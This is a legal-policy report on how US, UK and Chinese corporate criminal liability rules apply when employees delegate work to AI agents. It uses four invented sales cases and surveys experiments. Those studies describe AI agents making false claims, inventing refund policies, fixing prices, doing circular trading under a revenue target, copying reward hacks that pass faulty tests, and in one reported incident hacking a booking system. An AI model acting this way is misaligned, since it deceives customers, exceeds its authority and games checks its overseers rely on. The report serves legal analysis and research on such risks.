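# How organizational criminal liability shapes firms' oversight of deployed AI agents

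## Corporate crime, AI agents and four test cases

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict an organization of a crime, alongside or instead of the people who work for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all allow such convictions, but they differ on what makes the organization guilty. These differences now matter to firms whose employees hand work to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan and take actions toward a goal. An AI agent with access to a firm's email can, for example, send a customer a false statement. A court cannot try the software, and whether it can convict the firm depends on how the law ties the firm to its employees and, usually, on what some person knew. These rules also affect how much reason a firm has to monitor the AI agents its employees use.

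### Why a court can convict a company

The old common-law view was that a corporation could not commit a crime, though its members could. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 survey of US federal law, courts moved away from that view by first holding corporations guilty of failing to do what the law required, and later of doing it badly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, says in its 2022 options paper *Corporate Criminal Liability* that many of the earliest English cases involved railway operators. These early cases were easy because when a duty falls on the company alone, only the company can break it.

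Crimes that require a state of mind took longer to apply to companies, because a company has no mind. In *New York Central* (1909), a railroad was prosecuted for the illegal acts of its assistant traffic manager. The US Supreme Court upheld a 1903 statute that treated the acts of a carrier's employees, within the scope of their jobs, as the acts of the carrier. The Court reasoned that many offenses would go unpunished if companies could not be held responsible for what their people knew and intended. It described criminal liability as "only a step farther" than employers' existing duty to pay for harm their employees caused.

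Luskin (2020), in *Caring About Corporate “Due Care”*, thinks the step was much larger than that. Civil liability exists to compensate victims, so it makes sense to move the loss to an employer who can absorb it. Criminal liability requires blame, and a firm that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing blameworthy. Luskin is a practicing lawyer arguing for a new corporate defense, but the tension he describes is real, and the three legal systems resolve it differently.

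An older objection to convicting companies at all, which the Law Commission considered in the early 1970s, is that only the person who committed the crime should answer for it. On this view, punishing that person deters others best, and a fine on the company falls on shareholders who may be innocent. But shareholders take the profits when managers run a company well and the losses when managers run it badly, and it is hard to see why criminal mismanagement should be an exception. An English judge took much the same view in 2021, when Southern Water pleaded guilty to 51 counts of discharging untreated sewage into coastal waters. He accepted that the shareholders were not directly responsible, but fined the company £90 million so that its managers and those of other companies would feel the need to comply. The deterrence argument is harder to dismiss because it is a claim about how people behave,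 but it assumes that there is a guilty individual to punish, and with AI agents there may not be one.

### What a conviction brings

A company cannot go to prison, so prosecutors in England and Wales can pursue one only for an offense that carries a fine, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*. Besides fining a company, US courts can put it on probation, order it to repay victims, confiscate property and bar it from some kinds of business.

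Federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Two thirds had fewer than 50 employees. Judges fined 71% of the organizations. The median fine was $500,000 and the average was about $38 million, so a few very large fines account for most of the money. Judges also placed about 76% on probation, under court supervision, and ordered 16% to build a compliance program. These figures are a poor guide to how big companies fare because they omit firms that settled through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if the firm meets set conditions.

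British figures are less reliable. PoliticsHome reports more than 5,000 convictions of corporations and other bodies in 2020, in *Law Commission sets out options to Government*. The Law Commission urges caution with such statistics because court records confuse small companies with their owners, and even show some "corporations" receiving custodial sentences.

A conviction can exclude a company from public contracts, which for some firms is worse than the sentence. In the United States, the relevant agency decides whether to exclude the company and can also bar it from federally funded programs such as health care, according to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the manual that federal prosecutors follow. In the United Kingdom, exclusion is mandatory for some offenses and discretionary for others. A software company that sells mainly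 to government could easily survive the median fine but still fail after losing its right to bid.

The same conduct can instead lead to a civil claim or a regulator's penalty. A customer sues for compensation, while a regulator enforces the rules of its field, often without having to prove that anyone meant harm. Since 2022, for example, the UK Treasury has been able to penalize a company for breaching financial sanctions without showing that the company knew or suspected anything. It needs to prove the breach only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and no conviction follows. A conviction adds public blame, and Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues for a new offense partly because reporting rules may reveal what happened but cannot mark it as wrong.

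Officials partly choose which route a case takes. US prosecutors consider what sanctions a civil or regulatory action could bring and how likely it is to bring an effective one, and British prosecutors treat a more effective and proportionate civil remedy as a reason not to charge. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, usually deals with banks through administrative penalties, but in 2021 it prosecuted NatWest. A Bradford jewelry business had deposited about £365 million with the bank over five years, £264 million of it in cash, while NatWest's system lowered the customer's risk rating. NatWest pleaded guilty to three offenses of inadequate monitoring and paid a fine of almost £265 million, in the first conviction of a bank under the UK's money laundering regulations. Unlike most crimes, these offenses consisted of the bank's own failure to monitor, so the court did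 not have to decide which employee's guilt to attribute to the bank.

### The act, the guilty mind and the attribution rule

Lawyers divide a crime into an act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, which is the mental state the crime requires. The act is the conduct the law forbids, sometimes together with its circumstances and results. In the English offense of fraud by false representation, the act is making an untrue or misleading statement. To have the guilty mind, the speaker must know that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, be dishonest, and intend to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or the risk of one. A false statement made without that guilty mind is not this crime, even if someone who relied on it lost money.

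Offenses differ in the mental state they require. People intend a result if they act to bring it about, and a court may also find intention where they knew the result was virtually certain. They are reckless if they see a risk and unreasonably run it. Knowledge generally includes willful blindness. According to the Law Commission, people who believe something is true and avoid confirming it count as knowing it, but if they only suspect it and avoid finding out, a court may infer that they knew. To decide whether someone was dishonest, a court establishes what they believed the facts to be, then judges their conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Negligence is falling short of a standard of care, often without having thought about the matter at all. Strict liability offenses require no guilty mind.

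A company can satisfy these elements only if the law has an attribution rule, which decides whose acts and mental states count as the organization's own. Acts are easier to attribute than mental states. When a shop assistant sells something, the shop sells it too, and when an employee drives a dangerous van on the employer's business, both the employee and the employer are "using" it. Similarly, an email from a salesperson's account might be the firm's statement as well as the salesperson's. It is harder to say that the firm knew what the salesperson privately knew.

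The United States, the United Kingdom and China attribute crimes to organizations in different ways. In the United States, the rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") makes an employee's crime the firm's crime. In the United Kingdom, under failure-to-prevent offenses, a firm is guilty of failing to prevent a crime by someone working for it. In China, an organization's offense is called a unit crime, and it must express the organization's own will. Where a firm's guilt depends on an individual's crime, this report calls the individual's crime the underlying crime.

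Firms try to avoid criminal liability with compliance programs, which include rules, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline meant to prevent and detect crime. The Department of Justice warns its prosecutors to watch for "paper programs," which exist in documents but change little in practice. A good program might lower the chance of a crime, persuade a prosecutor not to charge, or give the firm a defense in court. A firm deciding how much to spend on monitoring AI agents will care which of these benefits it can get.

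### AI agents and the parties around them

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes AI agents from AI assistants by what they do with information. Many assistants can look things up, but an agent uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting, often by operating other software, until it has finished a multi-step task. The regulators describe five levels of autonomy, from a tool that does only what a person asks in the moment to an autonomous actor that manages resources with little human help. The AI agents in the cases below are around the middle, at the level the regulators call "operator", where a person authorizes a piece of work and the software carries it out, handles routine exceptions and reports back.

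In law, an agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, and the standard American definition requires both sides to agree to the arrangement. Software is not a person and cannot agree in that sense, so calling it an AI agent does not make it a legal agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, nevertheless finds agency law useful for seeing what can go wrong. He takes the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. This is an outcome-only instruction, which sets a goal and leaves the means to the AI agent. It does not specify whether the AI agent may use any platform, or whether and when it must come back for consent.

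An employee-deployed agent is an AI agent that an employee sets to work on the firm's business, with or without the firm's approval. Its use involves three parties. The employee starts the agent and chooses its instructions and often its access. The firm employs that person, takes the revenue and can set the rules for such tools. The developer built the underlying model and usually knows nothing about the particular task. The three legal systems have to settle the firm's liability for these agents.

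The DRCF's members state that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce an organization's responsibility for complying with the law. This is straightforward for duties that rest directly on the firm, such as data protection, but the principle does not establish who had the guilty mind when the charge is fraud.

### Four test cases

This report uses four invented cases to separate these questions. In each, a salesperson at a large software firm connects an AI agent to the firm's email and customer database. The salesperson is not a manager, which matters under rules that depend on seniority. In the first three cases, the firm has approved the connection.

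In Case 1, the salesperson tells the AI agent to inform customers that the product holds a safety certificate, knowing that it does not. The AI agent sends the messages. The case isolates the attribution rule, because the employee's guilty mind is clear and the software does nothing that an ordinary email program could not have done. Any difference between the three countries here comes from how they treat firms, with or without AI.

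In Case 2, the salesperson gives the AI agent only a target, "close twenty contracts by Friday," and never mentions a certificate. When signed contracts come in unusually fast, the salesperson begins to suspect that the agent is winning customers with false claims, but does not open the sent messages to check. The case isolates an uncertain form of willful blindness, in which the salesperson has a suspicion but no firm belief. An employee who gives a human colleague such an order can also avoid looking, but the colleague knows what the messages said, whereas in this case no human does.

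In Case 3, the salesperson instructs the AI agent to claim only what the product documents support, and no one at the firm has reason to suspect a problem. The AI agent invents the certificate anyway. Customers read the same false sentence as in Case 1 and may lose as much money. Because no human has a guilty mind, the case tests whether there is an underlying crime for the law to attribute to the firm.

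In Case 4, the salesperson connects the AI agent without asking anyone. While working, the agent finds a password and uses it to enter a customer's server. Employees' unapproved use of AI tools is called shadow AI. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Meet Your New Colleague Already Making Decisions* describes it as a more immediate and less well managed risk than the systems a firm deploys formally. The case tests the effect of the missing approval, because the firm has had no chance to supervise a tool it does not know about, unless it should have been looking for one. The crime also changes, from deceiving a customer to entering a computer without permission.

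A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer, and it mentions AI agents by name. The order creates no new criminal liability, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, but it directs resources toward existing statutes on computer fraud and wire fraud. How those statutes apply to AI agents is still in dispute. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports a case in which a court rejected, at an early stage, the argument that an AI agent necessarily inherits its user's authorization to access a platform. By June 2026 the court's injunction was on hold pending an appeal. That argument relied on the user's own permission to be on the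 platform, but in Case 4 nobody at the firm had any right to be on the customer's server, and nobody told the AI agent to go there.

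## How misconduct arises when employees delegate to AI agents

The four test cases assume either that a salesperson would use an AI agent to mislead customers or that an AI agent would break the rules without being told to. Experiments support both assumptions. People behave less honestly when they can hand a dishonest task to software, as in Case 1 and perhaps Case 2. AI agents also break rules on their own when that helps them reach a goal, which could produce Cases 3 and 4. There may be nobody with a guilty mind when an agent breaks rules on its own, though there usually is when a person delegates the dishonest task.

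### Why people cheat more through software

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a long-established die-roll test of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported each result, earning from one US cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the others delegated the reporting to software. Some of those who delegated had to write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six." Others chose which of three sets of example reports, from fully honest to fully dishonest, the software would learn from. A last group only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

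About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose examples and 15% among those who set the dial. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a false rule has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the lie for the software to work out. The dial is a simple outcome-only instruction. The salesperson in Case 1 resembles the rule writers, and the one in Case 2 resembles the dial users. This is a problem for criminal law because the method that produced the most cheating also left the least evidence of what the person intended.

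The comparison with Case 2 is loose, though, because players in the die game had no honest way to earn more. Anyone who chose profit over accuracy could guess that the agent would misreport the rolls, but a salesperson who asks for twenty contracts may well want them won honestly. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many employees who set targets would be happy for an AI agent to lie.

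Employees also tend to type their instructions rather than turn a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among the rule writers. Participants asked for no more cheating from software than from human delegates. In a later experiment about tax, people did ask for slightly more cheating from software, wanting it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for a human delegate. Typing instructions to an AI agent does not seem, by itself, to make people much more dishonest. The danger is greater when the employee sets a goal without saying how to reach it.

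The larger difference was in how often the delegates complied. The researchers gave the instructions to human delegates, whom they paid to comply, and to four AI models. When told to cheat fully, the humans did so only about 25% to 40% of the time. The models did so about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax experiment, where participants earned money and had to pay the Red Cross 35% of what they declared. If a sales manager orders a junior colleague to lie about a safety certificate, there is a fair chance the colleague will refuse. The AI agent in Case 1 may be much less likely to refuse.

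These four models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may refuse more often, but the experiments give little reason to count on it, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain with warnings. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of each participant's instructions. A firm could add such bans automatically, but it would need to know in advance which lies to ban, such as lies about safety certificates in Case 1.

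### How AI agents break rules to reach a goal

A person can give an AI agent a reason to deceive without asking it to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates incentives to deceive from orders to deceive in a customer-service scenario. One set of instructions explicitly tells the agent to deceive the customer. Another doesn't mention deception, but tells the agent that cash refunds count against its record and that it should avoid paying one "by any means available." An employee could easily write an outcome-only instruction like the second without thinking of it as an invitation to lie.

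To study what AI agents do with a goal of this kind over a longer period, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), the researchers told the agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Some agents denied refunds by telling customers that a defect was normal product variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In runs with several competitors, some agreed to fix prices. Three formed a cartel, which lasted until one discovered that another was undercutting it.

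The AI agents also paid for their own computing time, so thinking about a complaint cost them money. Their reasoning logs show that some agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. Soltes describes the misconduct as deliberate and says the logs can sometimes read like evidence of a guilty mind.

The same simulation gives some idea of how often this happens. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails that competing AI agents sent one another in 20 runs. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misconduct, defined as a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Every run included misconduct. About 65% of the offending emails made false claims and about 21% involved collusion, such as one agent's proposal that rivals charge $2.50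 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and the models that ran the business best were no more honest than the others.

Judging by these emails, "deliberate" seems too strong as a general description. Li and colleagues had a record of the AI agent's reasoning for 218 of the offending emails, and it confirmed a bad intention in only 33, mostly cases of collusion. Their main analysis found no confirmed bad intention behind the false factual claims. The records are summaries and may omit some intentions, but much of the lying could have been carelessness. When an email made claims that the AI agent could have checked, it checked all of those claims immediately before sending only about 16% of the time.

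The false claims about payments are harder to interpret. The AI agents made 137 of them, and a bank ledger they could consult contradicted every one. In 73% of these cases, the AI agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. A jury would probably infer that a bookkeeper who did this was lying, but the right inference is much less clear for software that may have lost track of its own records.

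Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested theories of legal compliance on twelve models and found that stating the penalty for breaking a rule could backfire, because models then weighed the penalty against the gain instead of treating the rule as a legal duty. Each theory predicted the behavior of a different class of models.

### What a business target changes

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) isolated the effect of a target more cleanly. In its simulation, six AI agents run the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain. When the AI agents only had to maximize net income, the researchers saw no misconduct, and the roaster under evaluation never messaged its rival. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. In the instructions, they threatened to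 replace an AI agent that missed the target and left the choice of method entirely to the AI agents.

To meet the target on paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could record $30,000 in revenue. Auditors call this circular trading, and human firms have used it to inflate their accounts. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made such a trade in all three runs. When other models ran the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro took part in all three of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target but never took part, and in one reply it objected that the revenue would have no real economic substance.

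Adding one sentence to the instructions, either prohibiting fraud or warning of an audit, stopped the inflated trades. The AI agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. Three runs per pairing is a small sample, and few managers would write a target as blunt as this one. Still, adding the sentence takes almost no effort, and the salesperson in Case 2 left it out. The audit warning worked here, but Okamoto and colleagues found that naming a penalty could make matters worse. A firm therefore cannot assume that threats affect AI agents as they affect staff.

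The coffee simulation produced no misconduct when the agent had no target. This seems to conflict with the vending machine results, where a general instruction to maximize profit was enough to produce it. The two simulations used different models and markets. In the coffee simulation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also ran the other five firms, so a dishonest AI agent would have had trouble finding a partner. An employer probably has to test its own combination of model, instructions and counterparties, because results from one combination do not carry over reliably to another.

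### Which of these acts would be crimes

The researchers measured bad conduct, much of which might not be criminal even if a human did it. Pricing is one example. Competitors who agree on prices break US and EU competition law even if they never carry out the agreement. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that AI agents setting prices could reach above-competitive levels on their own, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how far prices rose. Customers overpay in both cases, but without an agreement there may be no offense, and the employee who wrote the instructions may not have known how they would affect prices.

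Counts of misconduct can also be misleading about criminal liability. In a vending machine contest in mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 earned the most money and broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, according to Vending Times (2026). Sol had suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The law prohibits price-fixing agreements, and breaking one helps customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Claude fabricated supplier bids. These look more like fraud, since they were false statements made for gain. To hold a firm liable for them, a prosecutor would still need a person who knew about them or, in some legal systems, another basis for blaming the firm.

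A firm also cannot infer from the 12.6% rate how often its own AI agents will lie, because the agents in that study were writing to other AI agents, with no human customers or colleagues involved. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says it is unclear whether the models detect that they are in an experiment. If they do, they might behave worse because no one can get hurt, or better because someone is watching.

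In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant hacked a system to do it. Axios called it the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The man was a customer acting for himself, so no employer was involved, but the incident otherwise resembles Case 4 because he gave the agent an innocent goal and it chose a method that would normally be a crime. One incident cannot show how common such behavior is, but it suggests that what Case 4 describes can happen outside a laboratory.

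### How cheating spreads between AI agents

In the examples so far, each AI agent misbehaved alone or with a willing competitor. A large firm may run hundreds of agents on shared files, where each can see what worked for the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this situation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and told the agent to report a problem it could not solve. An agent could pass only by cheating, which meant writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. To stay honest, it had to fail the test or report the problem.

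When working alone, 7% of the AI agents cheated. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

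These figures all come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, some less often, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test every time it saw one. The cheating also did not always last, since none of the 3,055 AI agents cheated when Vaid gave the networks a second problem. Every task was a programming problem, so it is unclear whether false sales claims would spread the same way.

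Suppose that the AI agent in Case 3 invents its safety certificate, the customer signs, and the firm's database records the message as part of a successful sale. Other salespeople's AI agents could find that message and reuse it, much as Vaid's programmers reused code that had passed. Catching the first lie might not prevent more. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the AI agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest AI agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat.

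A firm that finds the certificate in fifty customers' inboxes may have trouble tracing it to anyone's decision. Most of the salespeople involved would have given lawful instructions to AI agents, which then copied the claim from a shared file. The first salesperson's instructions might also have been lawful.

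## United States: the employee's crime is the firm's crime

Under respondeat superior, the doctrine used in American federal law, a firm is guilty if an employee or legal agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the firm. Prosecutors do not have to charge the employee, according to Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, but they generally have to show that one person committed the whole crime. They do not have to show that the firm itself did anything wrong. Most states prefer a different attribution rule, but the federal government brings most of the cases.

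### How the courts built the rule

In *New York Central*, a railroad's staff had given a sugar shipper illegal discounts on freight. The rule attributing their acts to the railroad came from the 1903 statute itself, and the Supreme Court did not say what should happen under statutes without such a rule. Luskin describes how lower courts nevertheless came to treat the decision as a general rule for corporate cases.

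*United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972) extended the rule. Businesses in Portland, Oregon had formed an association to attract conventions, and the member hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that did not contribute. The purchasing agent at Hilton's Portland hotel threatened to drop a supplier that had not paid. His managers had twice told him to stay out of the boycott, and he admitted he had ignored them because he was angry with the supplier's representative. The court of appeals still upheld the company's conviction.

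The judges reasoned that Congress wanted antitrust law to stimulate "a maximum effort by owners and managers" to keep their staff within the law. They also thought that antitrust crimes usually come from pressure to raise profits, which the company keeps. This second reason is weaker for crimes that earn the company little, but other federal appeals courts adopted the rule without limiting it to antitrust.

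The same court held that prosecutors need not prove that the employee had actual authority for the conduct. So if a salesperson uses an AI agent against company policy, the emails it sends would probably still fall within the scope of the job, because the salesperson is still selling the company's products.

The third element, benefit to the firm, rarely protects a defendant either. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998), a growers' cooperative argued that it was the victim because one of its officers had tricked it into spending its own money on illegal political donations. The court upheld the cooperative's fraud conviction because the jury could infer that the officer also hoped to win it favor with the Secretary of Agriculture. A firm can therefore be guilty even when its employee acts mainly for a bonus, as long as the firm also stands to gain.

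### When no single employee knows enough

Respondeat superior is harder to apply when each employee knows only some of the relevant facts. In 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by presenting several checks for smaller amounts. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved that instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

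Lawyers call this collective knowledge. An important limit is that the reporting offense also required willfulness, which the court found from evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, rather than by combining innocent states of mind.

Other courts have rejected collective knowledge for fraud. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for the intent behind a company's misleading statements in the mind of an individual official. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury combine what different employees innocently knew to find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. Both were civil cases, but their reasoning applies at least as strongly to criminal fraud, where the prosecution must prove intent to deceive.

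Suppose an engineer knows that a product has no safety certificate, and a support clerk sees an email in which an AI agent promised one. Under the First Circuit's approach, the firm might be treated as knowing that the email was false. But it is hard to see who intended to deceive the customer unless somebody put the two facts together and let the emails continue.

### Cases 1 and 2

The firm is guilty in Case 1, where the salesperson orders the lie. The likely charge is wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception using interstate communications such as email. The salesperson knows that the product has no certificate and wants customers to pay for it. The salesperson is liable even though software delivered the lie, because federal law treats people who willfully cause a criminal act as if they had performed it. It also does not matter whether the product works well, because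 the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who wins a deal with a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud without meaning to leave the victim worse off.

Selling is the salesperson's job and the firm receives the revenue, so the other two elements are easy to prove. The firm would be guilty even if it had just trained the salesperson to sell honestly.

Case 2 depends on willful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law and that criminal courts have since followed. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The salesperson who asked for twenty contracts by Friday has a suspicion, which may not be enough to meet the first condition. The second is even harder to meet, because the salesperson has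 only left the sent messages unopened.

In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a landlord who had rented a house to gamblers similarly never went to see what they were doing there. The Seventh Circuit overturned his conviction because, although he had shown no curiosity, he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. Courts draw this line differently, and some might treat a conscious decision not to look as deliberate avoidance. Some courts also accept reckless indifference to the truth as a form of fraudulent intent. But that idea fits people who make statements without caring whether they are true, and here the AI agent wrote the statements.

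Timing also helps the salesperson. They suspected nothing when they set the target, so any fraud would have to consist of letting the AI agent continue after the contracts began to pile up.

A conviction of the salesperson therefore looks unlikely in Case 2, and without a guilty salesperson there is no crime to attribute to the firm. Collective knowledge would not make the firm liable either, because no human at the firm has read the messages. Whether a court could count the AI agent as an employee is a separate question. But a court could reach the opposite result if the salesperson had taken the kind of deliberate step the landlord never took, such as switching off the AI agent's log or setting up a filter to hide customers' questions about the certificate.

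### What a compliance program is good for

The firm in Case 1 would be guilty even if it had an excellent compliance program, because the three elements of respondeat superior concern the employee, not the firm's efforts to prevent the crime. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the crew of a tanker had dumped oily waste at sea and falsified the ship's records. The company managing the ship argued that prosecutors should have to prove it lacked an effective compliance program. The Second Circuit disagreed. It said a program might help to show that an employee acted outside the scope of the job, but the lack of one is not a separate element of the offense.

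Juries decide few of these cases, so the rule is usually less harsh on firms than it sounds. Of 3,485 corporate prosecutions between 1992 and 2019, only 29 went to trial and reached a verdict, according to a count in Cleary Gottlieb's *A Playbook for Corporate DOJ Investigations*. What happens to a guilty firm depends mostly on whether prosecutors charge it and on what terms they settle, and they consider its compliance program in both decisions.

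Prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to help them judge a firm's compliance program. They consider whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. They assess it both at the time of the crime and at the time of the charging decision, so a firm can improve its position by strengthening the program after the crime. The crime alone does not prove that the program failed. If the program caught the misconduct early enough for the firm to fix and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the program was working. Their assessment also affects the penalty in a settlement and whether the firm must accept an outside monitor.

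### How the program changes the fine

If a case does reach sentencing, the judge consults the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. The judge starts with a base fine, normally the largest of three figures: an amount from a table of offense levels, the firm's gain, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises if the firm has a criminal history or obstructs the investigation. It also rises if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, and by more in larger companies. In Case 1 only a junior salesperson took part, so the score would probably stay at 5. Each score corresponds to a minimum and maximum multiplier for the base fine.

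With a base fine of $10 million, the figures are as follows.

| Credit the firm receives | Score | Multiplier | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program (minus 3) | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Effective program and full self-reporting credit (minus 8) | −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

To get the full five points for self-reporting, the firm must report promptly, before an investigation or disclosure is imminent, and must cooperate and accept responsibility. This credit alone would reduce the score to 0. Every score of 0 or less has the same multipliers, so this firm would face a range of $0.5–2 million with or without a program. The program may still be worth its cost if it finds the crime in time for the firm to report it.

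A firm loses the program credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime after learning of it. It also generally loses the credit if a senior executive, the head of a unit with at least 200 employees, or someone responsible for compliance took part in the crime, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. The firm can keep the credit despite such involvement if its compliance chief reports directly to the board, the program detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the firm reported it promptly, and nobody responsible for compliance was implicated. A firm could therefore lose the credit if a sales director guessed how the AI agents were winning contracts and chose not to find out.

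### The enforcement policy of March 2026

A firm may be able to avoid charges altogether rather than just reduce its fine. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice issued its first Department-wide enforcement policy for corporate crime, replacing the separate policies of its divisions and local offices. Under the policy, prosecutors promise a declination, which is a decision not to charge, if the firm meets four conditions. The Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* lists them: the firm must disclose the misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully, and remedy the misconduct promptly, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. The firm must also give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims.

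Aggravating circumstances include especially serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and previous offenses, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. Prosecutors can still decline to charge a firm when these are present, but they don't promise to. The law firm Paul Weiss says the policy widened the repeat-offender factor, so an earlier case about similar misconduct can count against a firm no matter how old it is.

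The firm must make the disclosure to the Department's criminal prosecutors. Telling only a regulator generally does not qualify. If an internal whistleblower raises the problem, the firm must report it as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. It can then qualify even if the whistleblower reached the Department first.

These conditions are difficult for a firm that finds a false claim about a safety certificate in an AI agent's outgoing mail. A salesperson may have ordered the claim, as in Case 1, or the software may have produced it on its own, as in Case 3. The firm cannot tell whether it has a crime to disclose until it recovers the salesperson's instructions. To get full credit for remediation, it must also analyze the root cause, discipline those responsible and keep proper business records. All of this is much easier if the firm stored the agent's instructions and logs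 from the start.

A firm that cooperates and fixes the problem can still miss a declination, either because its good-faith report was late or misdirected and so did not count as voluntary (lawyers call this a "near miss") or because there were aggravating circumstances. Unless those circumstances are particularly bad, the firm gets a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as it keeps its promises. The agreement lasts less than three years, involves no outside monitor, and sets a penalty 50% to 75% below the bottom of the Guidelines range. For firms that qualify for neither outcome, prosecutors choose the terms and can cut the fine by no more than half.

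Program credit can greatly reduce the penalty in a near miss. Suppose a firm with the same $10 million base fine gets two points for cooperating and accepting responsibility but none for self-reporting. Without program credit, its score is 3 and its range is $6–12 million, which the discount reduces to a penalty of between $1.5 million and $3 million. With program credit, its score is 0, its range starts at $500,000, and the penalty is between $125,000 and $250,000. However, a report made too late for a declination might also be too late for the firm to keep the program credit.

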